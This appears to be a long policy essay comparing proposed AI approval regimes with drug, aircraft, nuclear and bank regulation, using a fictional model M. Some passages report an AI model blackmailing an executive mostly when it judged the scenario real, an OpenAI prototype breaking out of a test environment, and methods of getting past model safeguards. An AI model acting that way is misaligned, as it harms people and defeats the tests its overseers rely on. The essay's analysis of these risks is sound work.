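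The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, copies drug regulators' practice of weighing benefits against risks. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a cancer drug, reviewers can compare months of life gained with deaths from side effects. For an AI model, they would have to weigh the time it saves millions of people against a small chance that someone uses it to build a weapon, whose victims might never have used the model.

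### What a good test result leaves out

Drug trials and aircraft certification both rely on tests before release to predict what happens afterwards. In a Phase 3 trial, patients take roughly the dose that later patients will take. But people who use an AI model will combine it with prompts, tools and software that may not exist when the provider tests it. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such additions in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and found that most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

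Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose M completes a hacking exercise on 2% of attempts, and testers report that it usually fails. If the attempts are independent, a user who uses a program to run M on the exercise 100 times, and who can tell when an attempt has worked, has about an 87% chance of succeeding. The test measured what M could do with the testers' effort and equipment, which is a lower limit on its ability.

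The number of users matters too. If testers hold 100,000 conversations with M and get no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, by the same arithmetic as for the symptom app. At 50 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 1,500 dangerous answers. Rare side effects also appear after a drug goes on sale, but they occur by chance. Some of M's users will look for ways around its safeguards and tell others when they find one, so the failure rate can rise after release without any change to the model.

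Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated it was being tested. The model's statements do not prove what caused its choices, but a gap that large makes a clean safety test result hard to trust. Drug researchers don't tell patients which treatment they are getting because people's expectations affect the results. AI evaluators would have to hide the test from the model, which gets harder as models improve.

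### Harm before release and new versions every month

Drug and aviation law cover testing as well as release. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people, and prototype aircraft fly under experimental certificates that normally keep them away from crowded areas. But most plans for approving AI apply only when a company is ready to release the model.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during such testing. One of the two OpenAI models involved was an internal prototype, and according to Tech Policy Press (2026) the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation. Testers often have good reason to switch safeguards off, since they want to see what a model can do without them. But a test of whether a model is safe may then need approval itself, as a Phase 1 trial does. *Certified Safe* comes closest to requiring such approval,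 because it proposes authorisation before training. It lists unsanctioned internal use among the five main obstacles to its plan. A regulator can see when a product goes on sale, but it may learn about internal use only from the company or a whistleblower.

Approval would also lag behind releases. If the FDA's ten-month review applied to M, the provider would get a decision on January's version in November, after releasing or shelving ten newer ones. Aviation regulators can review only what has changed, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. That works when engineers can isolate the effects of a change. New seats do not alter a plane's wings, but a little fine-tuning meant to improve M's spreadsheets may also change how it responds to requests for dangerous information.

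Anthropic's framework requires a new report only if a model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any the provider has released before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Most of M's monthly versions would probably not need one. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but the provider judges what counts as material, much as Boeing helped judge what was new about the MAX.

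### Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

Supporters of approval can reply that no regulator relies on a single test. Drug trials expose more people to a drug at each phase, and an AI provider can widen access in the same way, starting with a small group of trusted customers. This method is good at finding ordinary faults but weaker against misuse, because people who would try to use the model to build a weapon are unlikely to have access until the general release.

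Monitoring can catch some of those people later. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. The company said this hurt its relations with customers. Monitoring also works only while the model runs on the provider's computers.

Providers can withdraw an AI model they host far more easily than a company can withdraw a drug. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find 234 remaining gallons of Massengill's medicine, whereas a provider could turn off a hosted model within hours. This ease of withdrawal is a good argument for accepting less certainty before release, provided that the regulator can order a withdrawal. The argument does not apply to models with open weights. Withdrawal also comes too late if one user has already obtained instructions for making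 a dangerous pathogen. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes that killed at most a few hundred people each, and regulators could not learn in the same way from an AI catastrophe that killed millions.

### Approval without a licensing law in 2026

In 2026 the US government argued against licensing AI but sometimes decided who could use new models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down the remark. Officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, but according to Tech Policy Press the venture capitalist David Sacks still worried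 that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory. The White House cancelled the order in May.

President Trump signed a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Executive Order 14409 told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Providers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

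That clause limits only the section of the order that contains it. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department instead used export law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the directive covered both, though some news reports mention only Mythos. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

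The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day with other models. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found no universal method. Anthropic argued that one narrow method should not cause the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government had never published a standard for settling the matter, whereas in a drug trial the company and the FDA would have agreed beforehand what result counted as failure.

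The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

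On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's notice, which names both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactive work on security problems.

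According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI complied without a formal order, though it said this was not how it preferred to release models. The administration had lifted the limits by 8 July. A White House official disputed that OpenAI had received a "green light", saying companies need no such permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

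Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, gave the official position to the Financial Times on 3 July: "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He said an agency that made companies bring "a team of lawyers" before releasing a model would slow progress.

Krishnan was right that there was no agency, but the government had still kept one company's models off the market and delayed another's. A drug company knows the FDA's rules before it applies, and if it is turned down, it gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing. AI providers had none of these protections. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reports that civil society groups asked the government to disclose how it reviews models, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. The reviews are officially voluntary,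 but after what happened in June, a provider may not feel free to refuse one.

### The bills before Congress

Several bills would put some of this power into law. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing compulsory before release, according to Biometric Update. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, from July 2026, would set up a framework for testing models before deployment. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI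 safety framework* (2026).

As introduced in the House with bipartisan sponsors, the FRONTIER Act would require providers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but not to get approval before releasing it. The largest providers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's news of the OpenAI break-in as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret.

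The bill would therefore have reached a model like OpenAI's prototype before any release, if someone had recognised the danger in time. But the government would carry the burden of proof, and its orders would last 45 days if provisional and 90 if final, renewable only on a new finding. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent a repeat of June, because the Commerce Department justified its letter partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models.

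This version of the bill would not cover M. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and M was trained with 2.3 × 10^25. Officials could raise that threshold but would need a new law to lower it, even though training methods keep improving.

By early December Congress had three serious bills of this kind: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though the first version of FRONTIER would have done so for audits, transparency and incident reporting.

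Of the three, only MONITOR would require approval before each release, which makes it the closest to drug and aircraft law. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A statute could at least give a refused provider published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The regulator would also have to decide, for each of M's monthly versions, whether the old approval still held.

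## Nuclear licensing and harms that can be bounded in advance

A nuclear regulator licenses each reactor for a specific site and operator and supervises it until it closes, whereas drug and aircraft regulators approve a design that factories then produce in the thousands. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe often propose the nuclear scheme because it is meant to prevent accidents too severe to learn from after the fact. The scheme depends on engineers being able to estimate beforehand how bad an accident could get, which they can do fairly well for a reactor.

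### How an American reactor gets its licence

A company needs permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a power reactor, and separate permission to run it. According to *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, a guide from the Washington think tank Third Way, 98% of operating American reactors took this two-step route.

For the construction permit, the company submits a safety analysis report that describes the design and the site and analyzes hypothetical accidents. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the agency's staff then review factors such as earthquakes, the nearby population, the company's technical competence and its emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, reviews the application separately. A board of one lawyer and two technical specialists holds a public hearing,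 which opponents can ask to join as full parties. The company must submit a final version of its report before it can operate the plant.

Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence. The applicant specifies in advance which tests the finished plant must pass and what counts as passing, and the NRC allows operation only after checking the results.

The core of the application is a set of hypothetical accidents, called design-basis accidents, that the plant must survive without a dangerous release. The standard example is a sudden break in one of the largest pipes that carry cooling water. The designer must show that emergency pumps would get enough water to the fuel in time, even if one important component also failed. The company and the regulator therefore both know what the company has to prove.

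Designers also put several barriers between the radioactive material and the public, an approach called defence in depth. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Spare pumps and generators back up the cooling system. The licence also limits daily operation. For example, it sets how long a safety pump may be out of service before the operator must shut the reactor down. Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own inspectors at the plants, so it does not have to rely only on the company's reports.

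In 1986 the NRC stated that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. An American's chance of dying in an accident was then about 1 in 2,000 a year, so a plant could add about 1 in 2 million. According to an NRC policy paper, the statement "was not a regulation", though it influenced decisions about new requirements for existing plants. Analysts mostly check the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core instead, because it is easier to calculate. The usual benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years for each reactor.

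### Risk as a sum over accidents

The NRC estimates such frequencies by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident risk from the frequencies of initiating events and the failure rates of each barrier. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff, start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* writes the answers as a set of triplets, R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}, with a scenario, a likelihood and a consequence for each possible accident. Analysts who want a single number add the accidents up:

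risk = Σ fᵢ × Cᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of times a year accident sequence i happens, and Cᵢ is the harm it does. The sum is an average, so unlike the triplets, it doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. A mishap that costs $1 million once in ten years adds $100,000 a year, and so does a disaster that costs $100 billion once in a million years.

Analysts find the sequences by drawing event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree runs backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

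Take an initiating event that happens once in 100 years and two barriers that each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in a million years. Now let one tenth of the first barrier's failures also disable the second. The second barrier's failure rate, once the first has failed, rises from 0.01 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The accident frequency becomes 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.109, or about once in 92,000 years, which is eleven times higher. The same arithmetic shows which repairs would help:

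| Barriers | Accident frequency |
|---|---|
| Two, failing independently | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Two, with a tenth of first-barrier failures disabling both | 1 in 92,000 |
| The same two, after engineers halve the first barrier's failure rate | 1 in 183,000 |
| The same two, after engineers cut the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth | 1 in 500,000 |
| The same two, plus a third that the shared cause also disables | 1 in 100,000 |
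| The same two, plus a third that fails independently 1 time in 100 | 1 in 9.2 million |

In a reactor, the shared cause might be a flood that disables several diesel generators in the same basements, as happened at Fukushima in 2011.

The calculation gets less certain as it moves outwards from the reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* distinguishes three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core is damaged, which involves machinery that engineers understand well. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes. Level 3 estimates deaths and economic losses, which depend on factors such as the wind, and has the largest uncertainties.

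The first full assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, changed what engineers worried about. Siu and colleagues recount that it found small pipe breaks could matter more than the large break designers had prepared for. It also drew attention to human error and shared causes of failure. Critics attacked its probabilities, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, operators misread the resulting leak, and part of the core melted. Despite the criticism of its probabilities, the study had correctly anticipated this kind of accident.

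After Fukushima, critics compared the assessments with the operating record. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and three accidents had severely damaged five cores. That is about one damaged core per 3,000 years of operation, a far higher rate than the assessments implied. Siu and colleagues reply that this average treats all reactors as identical, although designs differ and plants have improved. They add that a PRA does not predict anything, just as knowing that seven is the most likely total of two dice does not tell a gambler the next roll. Both replies are reasonable, but they make a PRA very hard to prove wrong. The NRC never bases a decision on PRA results alone. It also considers safety margins, defence in depth, monitoring and compliance with its other rules.

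An assessment can also omit a hazard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objected that plant assessments considered only damage to the core and ignored the pools that hold used fuel.

### From reactors to AI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Six days later he and two colleagues wrote that the most powerful projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Altman later changed his mind, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. President Trump's 2026 order on AI states that it does not create any such licensing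 requirement.

The two 2023 proposals, one modeled on the NRC and the other on the IAEA, copy institutions with different jobs. The NRC decides whether a nuclear plant may run. The IAEA issues no licenses, and national regulators remain responsible for safety. Its inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, to check that governments that promised not to build weapons are keeping that promise. They can do this because the material is scarce and measurable. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh a stockpile, seal it and monitor it with cameras. An "IAEA for AI" that tested models for dangerous abilities would need a method the IAEA has never had to develop.

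Founding such a body would also be hard. Hatz reviews several studies of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under international control. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. It predicts no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

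Safety cases, another borrowed idea, have influenced AI developers more in practice. Britain requires nuclear site operators to write these structured arguments, in which each claim is supported by narrower claims and ultimately by evidence. It extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. For M, the fictional general-purpose model from earlier sections, the main claim might be that it does not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The provider could support that claim by arguing that M lacks the knowledge, that safeguards stop it from sharing what it knows, or that monitors would catch the customer in time. A reviewer can then see which of these arguments lack test results.

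The weakness of a safety case is that its writers set out to show that something is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate how likely each one is. They recommend using calculated risks as evidence within the case.

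### Attempts to calculate the risk of AI

Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice already commit to modelling the systemic risks of their most advanced models with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note that a neural network can't be broken down into parts with known failure rates, like a reactor's pumps and valves. Their method instead examines "aspects" of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (what it can reach or do, such as operate a browser) and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors ask what harm each aspect could lead to, then trace the path from the aspect to the harm and back again. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, because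 there is no data on unprecedented events to support finer estimates. They also record their assumptions, and a workbook combines the entries into a report card. The list of aspects pushes assessors to consider hazards that nobody has publicised, but they can still fail to recognise one.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went as far as producing numbers. They built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and calculated for each:

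yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each step, given success in the one before. They first estimated every factor without AI, then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks on two benchmarks of hacking skill. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Each had to supply about 50 estimates, with reasons, and revise them after a group discussion. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

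The best models of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised it considerably further. The size of the increase depended heavily on who was estimating. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another about such quantities, and disagreed more as the hypothetical model became more capable.

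Multiplying the factors makes such disagreements larger. If 100 gangs each attack 10 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage with each success, they cause $10 million of harm a year. An expert whose estimate of each factor is twice as high gets $160 million.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and two of their results show why. AI appeared to reduce the risk in the scenarios for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers trace this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, and this cut off the extreme outcomes that had kept the average high. All nine scenarios begin with a human attacker, so none covers what happened seven months later, when the OpenAI model broke out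 of its test environment and into Hugging Face.

### What limits the harm from a reactor

Even if analysts overlook a way a reactor could fail, they can still know roughly how bad the worst accident would be. They know the site and how many people live nearby. A large core holds about 100 tonnes of uranium fuel, and an accident cannot release more radioactive material than the site contains. Physicists understand how that material heats up, decays and spreads, and engineers have decades of records of pump and valve failures. Congress has also capped the industry's liability.

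The limit is firmer for deaths than for other losses. The NRC (1998) acknowledged that its safety goals cover health but not land contamination, although Chernobyl had shown how much such contamination could matter to society. Radiation from Fukushima killed few people, if any, but Japan's government estimates the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion yen.

A general-purpose model lacks even this partial limit. Pipes break whether or not the emergency pumps are working, but an attacker would wait until the pumps were out for repair. In the worked example, the first barrier fails 1 time in 100 because failures come at random. If someone finds a prompt that always gets past M's refusals, that barrier fails every time for anyone who has the prompt, and the 1 in 92,000 becomes about 1 in 900. The initiating event has no natural frequency either, because a person decides whether to cause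 it.

Nuclear regulators also have to plan for saboteurs, and they do so separately from probabilistic risk assessment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a "design-basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and tests the guards with mock attacks. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker's skill, budget and time, and require a model's safeguards to hold against that attacker. The description would need frequent revision, because attackers' tools improve along with the models.

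Copies of M also fail alike. Siu and colleagues reject treating reactors as interchangeable because they differ so much in design and operation, but copies of M are interchangeable. This helps testers, because what they learn about one copy holds for all, but the copies can also all fail at once. A thousand different systems that each fail once in 1,000 years produce about one failure a year, and people can learn from each. A thousand copies that all fail together once in 1,000 years have the same average failure rate, but people can learn only after the disaster. France, which built its reactors in a few standard series, had a mild version of this problem in 2022, when its operator kept a dozen of them shut to look for the same kind of corrosion.

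Nuclear fuel is easier to protect from theft than an AI model. The fuel is heavy and radioactive, and its owner can tell when it is missing. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a memory stick, and copying it would leave the original in place. The thief could then run the copy without a licensed site, trained operators or inspectors.

The formula also needs a figure for the consequences, and researchers do not agree on a maximum for AI. Suppose a regulator's list contains one scenario that kills 50 people once in 100 years and another that kills a billion once in a million years. The first adds half a death a year to the sum and the second adds 1,000. Nobody has data on the second, and if its estimated frequency is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 10 to 100,000 deaths a year. Murray and colleagues had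 a smaller version of this problem. The curves they fitted to the experts' estimates of attackers and damage need a highest possible value, but these quantities have no natural maximum, so the fitting procedure inferred one from the experts' ranges.

Jackson and colleagues, who discussed these problems with 22 experts at a workshop, think current estimates may be too low because analysts can model only a few of the possible scenarios. Most risk models also treat their factors as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the two factors share a cause, as in the reactor example. Murray and colleagues partly address this by making each step depend on the previous one and on the AI's benchmark score. But the catastrophes have not happened, so no one can check the results against outcomes the way insurers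 check flood models against records of floods. An estimate that is probably too low can still help a company decide which precaution to take first, but it cannot show that a model is safe enough to license.

### Inspecting chips

Some researchers reply that AI has its own physical bottleneck. Hatz describes proposals that treat advanced chips as AI's equivalent of bomb-making material. Under one, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to non-members.

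M was pretrained on 20,000 chips over 26 days. A data centre of that size has an address and an owner and uses a great deal of electricity, so a government could license it and station inspectors there. The inspectors could check the security around the weights and ask which training runs were under way. Such a licence would cover a model from the start of training, unlike most plans for approval before release.

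Chips are a much weaker control point after training. A single server with eight chips could probably run a stolen copy of M, and smaller models that learn from M's answers need far fewer chips than M. Unlike plutonium, chips also have millions of ordinary uses, and an observer outside the building cannot easily tell whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of chip-rich countries would repeat the inequality that critics blame on the nuclear regime. Licensing data centres could limit for a while who can build a model like M, but it would not limit the damage from a copy that had already escaped.

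### Using the method without trusting the total

Probabilistic risk assessment may be worth doing even if nobody believes the final number. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful before anyone assigns probabilities, because it reveals hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps an attacker would find hardest. The Reactor Safety Study supports their argument, since its list of neglected dangers held up better than its numerical estimates. Later assessments showed how dangerous a total loss of power could be, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand one.

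An analyst drawing the event tree for M might notice that the provider relies on refusal training and on a filter that is a language model trained on similar examples, so the two barriers would probably share weaknesses. The table is still useful even if all the inputs are guesses, because it shows that making the refusals twice as reliable helps less than reducing the shared failures, and that adding a completely different kind of barrier helps most. For biological weapons, that might be a rule requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

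Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models on different assumptions and relying mainly on the conclusions they share. They would record the evidence for each assumption and revise the analysis when an assumption no longer holds, such as after the arrival of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack. Experiments can check parts of the analysis, for example by measuring how much further novice hackers get with an AI model's help. M's provider could update the analysis for each monthly version more easily than it could obtain a new licence each time.

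Officials may remember the total without its caveats. If the law set a limit of 1 in 10,000, every company would have a reason to choose assumptions that gave 1 in 11,000. The NRC reduced this incentive by keeping its safety goals out of its regulations.

### Did licensing stifle nuclear power?

Opponents of licensing AI often point to the American nuclear industry as a warning. An old NRC brochure records that about 100 planned plants entered the licensing process but did not complete it, "for various reasons". In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

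NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, counters that the NRC has never refused a licence to a utility that chose to finish its reactor. But a regulator can stop projects through delays and new demands without refusing a licence. NIRS itself mentions utilities that cancelled plants after hearings exposed defects that were too expensive to fix, though it regards those cancellations as the system working.

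Later projects had troubles that licensing does not explain. *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, by Beyond Nuclear, another anti-nuclear group, follows the four recent reactors that reached construction, all of which had licences. The owners of the two in South Carolina abandoned them after spending nearly $10 billion, amid findings of corruption. The two in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, after their cost had more than doubled from the original $14 billion. Utilities had also cancelled many plants in the 1970s and 1980s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing was expensive. Licensing probably made an expensive technology more expensive, but these records are not enough to tell by how much.

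A year of review, which adds about a tenth to a ten-year reactor project, would weigh far more heavily on M's monthly versions.

### The NRC's overhaul of its own rules

Executive Order 14300 also directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The proposal also covers oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

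The agency completed some narrower changes in the autumn of 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants may now cite test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has demonstrated, but must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC explains in the rule that the executive order called for its reviews of such designs to focus solely on the risks that a new use might bring.

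Another rule is meant to shorten contested hearings, which often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year, partly by starting them while its staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the NRC also limited its advisory committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

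The NRC says the new hearing rule leaves the standards for a licence unchanged. If so, the agency has conceded that some of the delay did not improve safety, which supports part of the industry's complaint. The rule came about fifty years after the NRC opened, and it carries out instructions from Congress, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and from the president. Microsoft's experts had warned that early decisions about testing schemes are hard to scale down, and a new AI agency could have the same difficulty.

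The NRC could loosen its procedures because it had decades of evidence about what mattered. Siu and colleagues describe earlier cases in which PRAs justified relaxing a rule, for example by showing that the risk of brittle reactor vessels cracking was much lower than engineers had estimated. The agency can also reserve its advisory committee for novel designs because it knows what an ordinary design looks like. An AI regulator in its first years would have no such record to use in deciding which checks it could safely drop.

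Of these changes, AI providers would most like to copy the rule on earlier test data, because it would let M's provider cite last month's approval and explain only what was new. As with the rules for reviewing changes to an aircraft, the obstacle is that nobody can yet calculate everything that a round of fine-tuning has altered.

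## Bank stress tests and the search for a common measure of AI risk

Probabilistic risk assessment depends on estimates of how often accidents happen, and for AI those estimates are mostly guesses. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by assuming that a severe recession has already begun and calculating how much of each bank's own money would survive it. The method appeals to people who work on AI governance because it lets a regulator study a disaster without guessing its probability. But the calculation works only because a bank can state every loss in dollars and subtract it from a single fund, and an AI developer has no such fund.

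### How the Federal Reserve tests a bank

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. When borrowers default, the loss reduces capital before it affects depositors. Supervisors calculate the capital ratio by dividing capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. Under the standard American weights, $100 billion of ordinary company loans counts in full, the same amount of typical home mortgages counts as $50 billion, and US government bonds count as zero.

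The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, tests the largest banks, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets. Its staff describe the procedure in a memo, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*. Fed governor Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury during the first test in 2009, tells its history in a speech, Barr (2025), *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. The test has five steps:

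1. The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession. It sets out the path of 28 variables, such as unemployment, which must peak at 10% or more, and house prices. Banks that trade heavily also face a sudden market shock.
2. Each bank sends the Fed detailed data on its loans, investments and income.
3. The Fed runs the data through its own models, which estimate what the bank would earn and lose over nine quarters.
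4. The Fed subtracts the net loss from the bank's capital and finds the lowest point that the capital ratio reaches.
5. The fall from the starting ratio to the lowest one sets the bank's stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of a minimum ratio of 4.5%. The buffer cannot be smaller than 2.5%.

Take a bank with $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario it loses $45 billion, which leaves $75 billion, or 7.5%. The ratio has fallen by 4.5 points, so the buffer is 4.5% and the bank must hold 9% in all, or $90 billion. A bank that starts at exactly 9% and suffers the losses in the scenario ends at the minimum and can go on lending. If this bank drops below 9%, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. A safer bank that lost only $15 billion would see its ratio fall by 1.5 points, but it would still need a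 2.5% buffer. (These figures leave out the year of planned dividends that the Fed adds to the buffer, and the surcharge on the very largest banks.)

The 2009 test covered 19 institutions. Ten had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of those found private investors within six months. Since then, the largest banks' capital ratios have risen from about 5% to 12% or more. Barr credits the tests with part of this increase, though regulators also raised basic capital requirements in the same years.

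### Working backwards from failure

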